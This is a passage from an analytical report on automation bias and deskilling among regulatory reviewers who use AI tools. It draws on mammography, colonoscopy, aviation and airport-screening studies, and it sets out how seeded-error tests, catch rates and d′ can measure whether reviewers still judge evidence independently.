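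Slow review gives staff time to think and several layers of colleagues a chance to catch mistakes, and having to justify a conclusion in writing makes people engage with the evidence. Each of these safeguards can fail, however. Reviewers may grow used to a reliable tool over months, and a written justification is no protection if it reproduces the AI's reasoning. With several layers of review, everyone may assume that somebody else checked the output. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag.

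Stein also describes flight simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they would not. Reviewers who say they always check the AI's work may likewise believe it and be mistaken.

According to the paper, there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation because large-scale use of AI there is so new. Most of its evidence comes from pilots and clinicians, who decide in seconds or minutes. Its claims about habits that form over months or years are therefore plausible predictions, though the evidence on patent examiners gives some indirect support for the part about time.

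The NRC already has guidance for judging how nuclear plants divide work between people and machines. An applicant must justify what it automates and show that operators can take over when the automation fails. Stein proposes that the agency meet the same requirements in its own reviews. For SimplifAI, which sorts power uprate applications into three bins, the NRC would have to explain why software should do the sorting, who monitors it and whether a project manager could still do it by hand.

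Stein also recommends five controls: independent verification of important findings, a clear statement of the AI's uncertainty, links to the evidence, regular practice without AI to prevent loss of skill, and named responsibility combined with monitoring of reviewers' behaviour. The monitoring would track how often reviewers change the AI's findings, and Stein suggests that a decline may be an early sign of bias. But the number of changes can also fall because the tool has improved. In the table of 400 checks, equally vigilant reviewers would go from 18 corrections to 3.6 with the better tool. An agency needs to measure the catch rate separately, for example with seeded errors, to tell a better tool from a less attentive reviewer.

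### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial in this field found that AI support improved screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women in Sweden who were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

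Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the gain didn't come from more false alarms. With AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance.

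This result is compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues chose the errors and measured how people responded to them, whereas the Swedish researchers measured the overall result of using a real tool, including the cancers it found that people would have missed. Radiologists may well have followed some of its mistakes and still done better on balance. An organisation deciding whether to adopt a tool should therefore compare all the errors in assisted and unaided reviews. The catch rate still matters because it shows how much of the possible benefit the organisation is losing.

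The design probably helped too. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, however low its score, and the time saved came from fewer second readings. A regulator would take a greater risk if it used AI to decide which parts of an application get almost no human attention.

AI support doesn't always raise detection, even in mammography. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study with an unusually high share of cancer cases, radiologists with AI took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. They raised far fewer false alarms, but their detection of cancer fell by 7%, which an organisation that measured only speed and false alarms would have missed.

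Regulators can't assume they will get the same result as the Swedish trial. The trial involved many thousands of similar images, and the researchers could find missed cancers by following the women for two years. A notified body might assess only a few dozen pacemakers, and a missed defect may take much longer to appear and may never be traced back to the review.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

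The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own conclusion before they read the draft. In a survey of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this as one of the "cognitive forcing functions" (steps that make people think before they accept an answer) that reduce over-reliance. For the sterile instrument, a reviewer who had written down "about four years" would notice that the draft says five, and someone would have to resolve the disagreement.

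People can still abandon a correct judgement after seeing the system's advice. Stein reports that in controlled studies of clinical decision support, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting the system. Most of the systems were much older than today's, but people are presumably no less tempted to defer when the advice is usually better.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainee radiologists revised their mammogram ratings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they had sometimes noticed something they had overlooked and sometimes just trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A regulator could also ask reviewers to explain why they changed an assessment, and require evidence from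 the file for any change, because the AI's disagreement is not itself evidence about the device.

This requirement makes the reviewer do most of the work the AI was meant to save. Stein therefore limits it to findings that are significant for safety. This is sensible, but somebody has to identify those findings, and if the AI does it, a dangerous item it misclassifies as unimportant will also miss the extra check. An agency could add a random sample of the items the AI classifies as unimportant, but a 10% sample would give any particular mistake only a one in ten chance of an independent check. Sampling is therefore better for discovering that the AI's sorting is unreliable than for catching each error.

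### Prompts and explanations

Less demanding forcing functions ask people to reflect on an answer they have already seen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts with people who used AI for writing tasks. The researchers planted errors in the AI's plans and drafts for three of the five tasks. Participants generally judged these tasks less accurately than the error-free ones. Not all the differences between prompts were statistically significant. Answering a prompt takes little effort, but reviewers who see the same question 400 times will probably learn to click past it.

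*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Making people wait before answering did not stop the misses, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Mixing in known targets and giving feedback did help, but mainly when the known targets resembled the real ones.

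Explanations let reviewers examine an AI's reasoning, but they may do little to reduce over-reliance. Stein describes a large randomised study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases with AI help. Accurate AI improved their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI reduced it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI's output included explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the small improvement over biased AI without explanations could have been due to chance.

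*Trusting the Tool* helps to explain the mixed record. In the research it surveys, explanations sometimes increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A statement that the manufacturer aged the samples "according to accepted principles" gives the reviewer nothing to check. If the explanation instead includes the calculation "183 days × 8 = 1,464 days", anyone who knows that five years is 1,826 days can see the error. Regulators could reasonably insist on explanations that can be checked in this way, which take little effort to produce, although even these can't reveal evidence that the AI left out.

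### Warnings and training

General warnings about AI errors have a poor record of preventing over-reliance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A reviewer who is told only that any of 400 findings may be wrong has no reason to check one more closely than another.

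A warning about a particular case can be more effective. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

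The trial tested the two additions together, so it doesn't show which one worked. The traffic light also gave physicians new information about each case, which may have helped them as much as any change in attitude. But a green light can be wrong. The second model, similarly, failed to dispute most of the errors about heart guidelines. Reviewers who checked less carefully whenever they saw green would miss errors of that kind.

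Many organisations offer training in AI literacy first. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of it, including how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show that the course was useless, but it does show that such a course is not enough. Stein reports better results in aviation when pilots experience deliberate automation failures in training than when they are only told that failures are possible. This reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, and for regulators, experts would have to spend time preparing realistic files with convincing mistakes.

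### A second reader

If two reviewers work independently and each catches 40% of errors, both miss an error 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In the example with four AI errors, an average of 1.44 would remain, compared with 2.4 with one reviewer. That gain shrinks, possibly to nothing, if both reviewers start from the same AI draft.

Evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second person made missing rare targets less likely and another in which it did not. They also note that a second reader may be too expensive. In the Swedish trial, most mammograms had only one human reader and the overall result was still better, so an organisation may get more from its second readers by assigning them selectively.

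It also matters when the second reviewer sees the earlier conclusions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientific journals and conferences often correct a reviewer's judgement only after it has begun to influence others, and proposes an independent check before the judgement counts. The paper is a proposal rather than an experiment, but it fits what is known about anchoring. A certification body could give the second reviewer the requirement and the manufacturer's file, and withhold the AI's draft and the first reviewer's conclusion until the second reviewer has written their own. This takes more work than a countersignature because the second reviewer has to review the file.

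## How reviewers lose skills or never acquire them

A second reviewer who gets only the requirement and the manufacturer's file must be able to assess the file without help. Most people who can do this today learned the work before their employers introduced AI. An organisation may later run short of them for three reasons. Experienced reviewers can lose the skill when they no longer practise it (deskilling). Newcomers may never acquire it, because the AI handles the cases they would have learned from. The people who could teach them may also leave.

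Losing a skill and never acquiring it need different remedies. People usually relearn a lost skill faster than beginners learn it, so practice may be enough for an experienced reviewer. A newcomer also needs somebody who can tell them whether their answers are right. An agency can lose its teachers through retirements and a hiring freeze, even if it uses no AI.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator gets less practice than before because the machine handles routine operation.

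Bainbridge also expected a delayed effect. The first people to supervise an automated plant are usually former manual operators, whose skills come from practice that their successors won't have had. Automation can therefore work well for years and then become less safe, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

The argument applies fairly directly to regulatory review. If an AI system handles the files in which the evidence plainly meets the requirement, the reviewer sees only the rest, such as conflicting test reports or a design with no precedent, and has no ordinary cases to compare them with. Someone who has checked the shelf life of fifty ordinary instruments will know what a normal ageing test looks like, and may notice that a new plastic is behaving strangely.

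Reviewers have more time than plant operators, so they can do their job even if they become slower or forget a formula, provided they still recognise that there is something to look up.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell by about a fifth, from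 28.4% to 22.4%.

In the same three months, the doctors also examined 734 patients with the AI's help and found adenomas in 25.3% of them. This was lower than their earlier rate without AI, although the difference could be due to chance. The result is still odd, because AI has raised detection in randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. Perhaps the doctors lost so much skill that the AI made up for only half of the loss. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more tired, since the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

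Budzyń and colleagues partly answered the first objection by showing that the decline remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so they could not rule out that other changes at the centres caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a "signal", which seems about right. The paper uses that term for evidence from a single study or from a design that leaves room for other explanations.

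A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
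|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI reliably helped only the inexperienced doctors, and only while they used it. Neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors' polyp detection changed reliably between the first and last phases. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five found them more often, and two found them about equally often.

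This doesn't rule out deskilling. Converted into detection rates, the experienced doctors' results are statistically consistent with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so they could have lost nearly as much as the Polish doctors. They also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who largely ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

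The timing may also explain why the results differ. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the researchers last measured their skill, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance while a system marked polyps for them. The Polish doctors may therefore have picked up a habit of searching less widely without forgetting what an adenoma looks like.

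Regulators don't plan to give up AI, so their reviewers are more like the Polish doctors. A reviewer who uses AI on most files and then has to assess one without it, during an outage or as an independent check, might show the same narrower habits. But this is an analogy, since spotting a polyp on a moving image takes seconds, and neither study can show how quickly an engineer forgets how to judge a stress calculation.

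### Learning new skills with AI

Experiments with learners are closer to the situation of a new reviewer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a software library they had never used. One group could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and had not been reliably faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding and understanding errors in code, a skill needed to supervise code written by AI.

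*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares this trial with similar ones, reports, based on screen recordings, that participants who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn, while those who delegated the work to the AI tended not to. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked questions may already have been keener to learn.

Fan and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT to some of 117 participants for an essay task. Their essays improved, but the researchers could not detect any difference in how much they learned. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it, enough to move an average person down to roughly the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

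Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result. They gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored higher, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. Again, people who asked for explanations benefited most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

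Together, the trials suggest that how people use AI affects learning more than whether they use it. They don't prove this, because people who choose to ask for explanations may differ from people who don't. The trials also measured learning over hours or days, but a reviewer takes years to become competent.

A new reviewer can ask an AI why a clause requires evidence for a particular storage temperature, try the calculation themselves and have the AI criticise it. They can also ask for a draft finding and edit it, which a trainee with a deadline has reason to prefer because it is quicker.

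There is also some evidence that professionals can train successfully with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI had better quality measures in later examinations than trainees who learned without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. The kind of help may also matter. When an AI marks a polyp, the trainee can see it at once and learns where to look, but a new reviewer who is given a draft finding doesn't learn in the same way unless they work through the evidence behind it.

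### Staff losses at the NRC and the FDA

New reviewers at the NRC may have fewer people to learn from. In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate committee that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior executives and subject experts, and had added 59 (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). Crowell predicts that "interns and fellows" will replace the senior experts (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*).

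The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the NRC's staffing in *Nuclear Power* (September 2026). It found a net loss of about 500 people from July 2024 to June 2026, most of whom retired voluntarily. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which plays down the harm from the losses, gives more of GAO's figures: about 740 people left, 270 joined, and the workforce shrank from 2,957 to 2,477. GAO counts more new staff than Crowell partly because its review covers a longer period. By spring 2026, arrivals again outnumbered departures.

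The reasons for these losses include retirement and higher pay in the nuclear industry, but not AI. A government hiring freeze also kept the NRC from replacing people. In 2025, managers could hire during the freeze only if they showed that a position was critical to the agency's mission. That case is easier to make for a specialist than for a beginner who needs years of training, so such a rule can also reduce the number of future experts.

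GAO reported that most of the NRC officials and outside stakeholders it interviewed "were not concerned about NRC's ability to ensure safety" or to complete reviews on time. This is evidence that the agency is not failing, but it consists of opinions. Half of the stakeholders had hired former NRC staff, which suggests that many were nuclear companies. A company knows immediately when a review is late, but may not learn for years that a reviewer missed a flaw.

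The NRC's recent speed supports the optimists. In September 2026 it approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, credits AI with shortening reviews. A larger staff also does not guarantee better results. Freedom Bunker points out that the NRC grew to about 4,000 people by 2010 for an expected wave of applications, most of which came to nothing, and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant.

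However, Crowell doubts that the speed will last. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, a Senate committee's account of the same hearing, Crowell says the agency has met its targets while handling roughly one application at a time. Reviewing several applications for different technologies at once would be harder, and Crowell also worries about having the right skills to review some advanced reactors. A specialist's long experience with conventional reactors wouldn't fully solve that problem, but someone who has examined many designs can at least teach others how to question a new one.

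The NRC can't yet say precisely which skills it lacks. It has missed several deadlines for a planning tool meant to record its current workforce and project its critical needs, and the tool is now due by the end of December 2026. Congress had given the agency three special hiring and pay powers, but in the two years to July 2026 it used only one, to award 18 people bonuses totaling $335,000. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) lists advanced reactor licensing among the areas that need prompt attention, partly so that the NRC has enough knowledgeable staff for its reviews.

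Replacing an expert can take much longer than filling the post. In *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, Cary describes GAO's findings about the Hanford site, where Department of Energy employees oversee contractors who clean up nuclear waste. Someone who has worked there for two to five years may still count as a "new hire", and a project director can need up to ten years to qualify fully. Like regulatory reviewers, these employees judge other people's technical work on nuclear safety, though they don't review licence applications.

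The FDA lost staff more abruptly. According to Athni, the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some of them in May. When it announced the cuts, the department said they would not affect reviewers or inspectors. Athni nevertheless warns that sudden cuts can leave the agency without enough people to verify what Elsa produces, and that reviewers who let AI synthesise the evidence may gradually lose the ability to judge it.

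Athni presents this as a risk and gives no measurements. No published study seems to have tested regulatory reviewers' unaided skill before and after they began to use AI. GAO counted the NRC's staff but didn't measure how well they can assess an application. A before-and-after study is also becoming harder to run, because it needs reviewers who haven't started to use AI, and few remain at an agency like the FDA.

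### Routine exchanges as training

A proposal from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, shows how an agency could unintentionally remove training cases. Dave, who leads a research group there, wants to speed up the exchanges between the NRC and companies that apply for reactor licences. Reviewers audit the companies' documents, send formal questions and ask companies to confirm facts, and each exchange can take a long time. Dave's team analysed more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors and found that 95% of the interactions had no "blocking" issue, which apparently means one that stops the review from moving forward.

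Under the proposal, AI agents would act as intermediaries and resolve the non-blocking issues. It would add a quick path for lightweight exchanges and keep a separate one for formal questions. Dave currently estimates that a review would cost $28 million and take 15 months. By comparison, the review of the NuScale reactor design cost $500 million and took seven years, ending around 2020. Nobody has yet run a whole licence review the proposed way.

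The count does suggest that a lot of expensive correspondence is about minor matters. But a reviewer may learn from an exchange that raises no serious problem. The company's reply can show how engineers normally justify a design choice, how much detail a good answer contains, and whether the reviewer's question was sensible. Reviewers later use this knowledge to recognise unusual answers.

Suppose a new reviewer would handle 100 exchanges a year without AI agents, five of them with blocking issues. If agents take over the other 95, the reviewer will need 20 years to handle 100 exchanges. All of these will be difficult, so the reviewer will also get little practice in telling a routine answer from a troubling one. Bainbridge described a very similar problem.

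The 95% is also known only in hindsight, because Dave's team classified exchanges that people had already dealt with. An AI agent would have to recognise a new issue as minor while it was still open. If it wrongly treated a blocking issue as routine, a reviewer with little experience of routine cases would find it hard to notice.

How much training an agency would lose depends on what kinds of requests make up the 95%, and the count alone doesn't show this. Reviewers learn almost nothing from requesting a missing drawing, but they may learn a great deal from asking why a company chose a particular safety margin, even if the answer is satisfactory. The NRC could let AI handle the first kind of request and assign some of the second kind to trainees.

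### Whether AI leaves more time for judgement

Supporters of AI see the loss of routine work as a benefit. A reviewer who spends less time looking for documents can spend more on difficult questions, which also provide practice. AI can explain an unfamiliar subject at any hour, without making a newcomer feel foolish for asking. Carusone's hope that new NRC employees will use AI to draw on decades of knowledge is plausible in this sense, and Contractor and Reyes's result gives it some support.

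Losing a skill doesn't always reduce safety. An engineer who can no longer use a slide rule is no worse at reviewing a reactor. If software finds earlier decisions more reliably than people do, reviewers have little reason to keep practising archive searches by hand. The skills that need protecting are those the human check depends on, such as recognising a faulty inference or noticing that a file lacks a test it should contain. Losing these would matter much less if AI eventually made the human check unnecessary, but the current rules rely on that check.

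Managers decide whether the time saved goes into judgement. NRC officials told GAO that efficiency measures could reduce the agency's staffing needs by about 300 full-time positions, according to Freedom Bunker. The White House's proposed 2027 budget would cut 196 positions. Commissioner Doug Weaver says the agency is changing how it licenses reactors, not simply asking fewer people to work faster. That may be right, but hours cut from the budget are no longer available for difficult questions or teaching.

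### Scheduled work without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where they couldn't. Aviation has done both. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it believed constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft quickly.

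*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) shows which skills need practice. Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

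Reviewers' work is almost entirely mental, so regulators should give more weight to this result than to the reassuring one about hand control. It also suggests that what reviewers practise matters. A reviewer who writes the report but takes the list of issues from the AI is practising writing, not review. Useful practice would start with the application and have the reviewer decide what to look for.

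An agency might have reviewers assess one file in ten, or one technical section in ten, without AI. If AI saves the same amount of time on every file, the agency would give up a tenth of the time saved. The applicant can still benefit from AI, because the reviewer can run the tool afterwards.

One in ten may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If deskilling caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. The doctors may have lacked feedback, since a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. A reviewer's practice is therefore likely to be more useful if an experienced colleague assesses the same section and they discuss what each missed.

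### Apprenticeship

Newcomers need many more unaided cases than experienced reviewers do. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainee doctors' detection of adenomas improved after more than 140 supervised colonoscopies. A reviewer can't assess 140 reactor licence applications in a career, or complete 140 full pacemaker assessments in a few years, but can practise on smaller units of work, such as one accident analysis or one sterilisation report. The agency's old files contain plenty of these.

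In an exercise based on an old application, the trainee reads the file as the company first submitted it and writes down the questions they would ask. They then compare their list with the original reviewers' questions and the company's answers. SimplifAI can retrieve that material in minutes, but it should do so only after the trainee has written the list. The exercise takes no time from live reviews, although the trainee may learn to look only for problems that somebody has already found.

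An employer could also use the AI as a tutor, set up to give trainees explanations, hints and criticism of their own drafts, but no finished findings. The trials on learning give reasonable grounds for trying this, although people who are forced to ask for hints may learn less than those who choose to.

A trainee also needs an experienced reviewer, because whoever wrote the original questions in an old file may have missed something. Experienced reviewers already have live applications to assess, and an agency that counts only completed reviews gives them no credit for teaching. The agency would have to schedule time for teaching, say half a day a week for each trainee. Where too few experts remain, it could pay retired reviewers to come back part-time to teach while they still remember the work.

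## Testing whether a reviewer can judge independently

Regular work without AI keeps reviewers in practice, but it doesn't show how good they are. An organisation that relies on human review needs to know whether its reviewers can reach a sound conclusion from the evidence alone, and whether they still do so after seeing an AI's answer. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other, so a single test score isn't enough.

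### Unaided examination on a past file

The most direct test is to have the reviewer assess an old application, or one section of it, without the AI. Examiners then compare the findings with what the agency knows about the file. This measures whether the reviewer can do the task at all.

The test's weak point is its answer key. If the key consists of the original reviewer's findings, a candidate gets no credit for spotting something that reviewer missed. Files with flaws that later came to light, like the Quad Cities power increase, give a better key, but specialists remember famous failures. An agency could instead have several experts separately mark the problems in a file, and add to the key any further problem that a candidate finds and the experts accept.

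A single file may contain only two or three serious problems, too few to distinguish a careful reviewer from a lucky one. Candidates also know they are being examined, so the test measures what they can do when they try, which may be better than their routine work when they have several files to review.

### Seeded errors

Examiners can plant errors to give the reviewer more problems to find. An error in the AI's draft, such as 183 days changed to 138, tests whether the reviewer checks the draft against the file. An error in the applicant's evidence tests whether the reviewer recognises a flawed product or study.

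*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal planted nine major errors in each of three research papers and asked 607 peer reviewers to take part. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of scientific publishing, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found one error or none. A regulator's staff may well do better, since peer reviewers don't answer for a product's safety, but nobody should assume that staff catch 90% of errors without measuring it.

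Physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients did about as badly. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as false statements, which is some evidence against the common belief that omissions are harder to spot. But a message to a patient, unlike a technical file, is short enough for a reader to hold all of it in mind.

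A test should include errors of omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. If examiners only alter numbers and words, they will mostly test for errors that a second AI could find more cheaply. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A test of human reviewers can have the same weaknesses.

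### False threats in airport X-ray images

Airports have seeded errors into routine work for decades, using a method called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the object was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The system records every hit and miss, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

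Threat image projection also makes threats appear more often. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, studied an airport where 2.9% of bags showed a projected threat. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the higher frequency may itself keep screeners more alert.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But hit rates were higher for projections than for covert tests, where screeners found 79% of the items. An airport can therefore use the scores to rank screeners or follow a trend,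 but a screener who detects 90% of projections probably detects fewer than 90% of real threats.

Some projections are too easy. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. The average hit rate at the airport also rose over the four years, to 90% or more. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the stored images each year, but the data don't show whether the screeners became more skilled or learned to recognise the images.

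Projections can even make screeners less careful, because once the system has reported that a bag contains no projection, a screener may assume that it contains no threat either. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep doing covert tests. A reviewer who has found the seeded error in a file might also stop looking for real ones.

### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors. The catch rate in the test is 80%, but with other errors of the same difficulty the same person might have caught 14 or 18. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a share *p* of *n* errors, its limits at 95% confidence are

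(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, this gives (0.896 ± 0.200)/1.192, or about 58% to 92%. The result is compatible with a reviewer missing anywhere from one error in twelve to two in five.

A test needs more errors to prove a high catch rate. If a reviewer's true rate is exactly 90%, the chance of catching *n* errors in a row is 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29, so a reviewer has to catch 29 out of 29 to show a rate above 90% with 95% confidence. If the agency allows one miss, the test needs 46 errors.

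Such a standard would fail many good reviewers. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. Unlimited retakes would let weaker reviewers pass, since one who catches exactly 90% would have about a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To avoid both problems, an agency needs to use a longer test or accept a weaker claim about what passing shows.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. In the airport data, while projections were still reasonably difficult, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and cite advice that values above 0.9 are ideal. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 to 728 projections per screener in half a year, depending on the period,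 and in the last period no screener saw that many.

Buser and colleagues found that the standard Spearman–Brown formula describes how a test's reliability changes with its length. If a test has reliability *r*, one *k* times as long has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If a test with 100 errors has a reliability of 0.7, one with 20 errors would have a reliability of about 0.32. If reviewers resembled the screeners, about two-thirds of the variation in their scores on a 20-error test would be due to chance. Reviewers may differ more than trained screeners do, which would make the test more reliable, but ranking them on 20 errors would still be risky.

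No regulator can show a reviewer hundreds of seeded errors in six months. At one a month, even 29 errors would take almost two and a half years. Short tests are more useful for measuring a whole department and for finding serious weaknesses, since someone who catches 5 of 20 errors clearly needs help.

The errors also need to vary in difficulty, and if two reviewers take different tests, the tests need to be of similar difficulty. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* gives similar advice for airport screeners, whose scores depend partly on the angle of the object and the clutter in the bag. In a technical file, a figure that only a materials specialist would doubt is harder to find than one that contradicts the next page.

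### False alarms

A reviewer could catch every seeded error by rejecting every finding. The test therefore has to include correct findings and count how many of them the reviewer rejects. Suppose it has 20 wrong findings and 80 correct ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong findings caught | Correct findings rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2.1 |
| B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1.8 |
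| C | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 0 |

The last column gives the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It measures how well a person tells wrong findings from correct ones, whatever their general level of suspicion. To calculate it, an examiner converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, *z*, and subtracts:

d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Reviewer A's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Reviewer C has the same catch rate as A but rejects correct findings as often as wrong ones, so C's d′ is zero. Reviewer B catches more errors than A, mainly because B is more suspicious.

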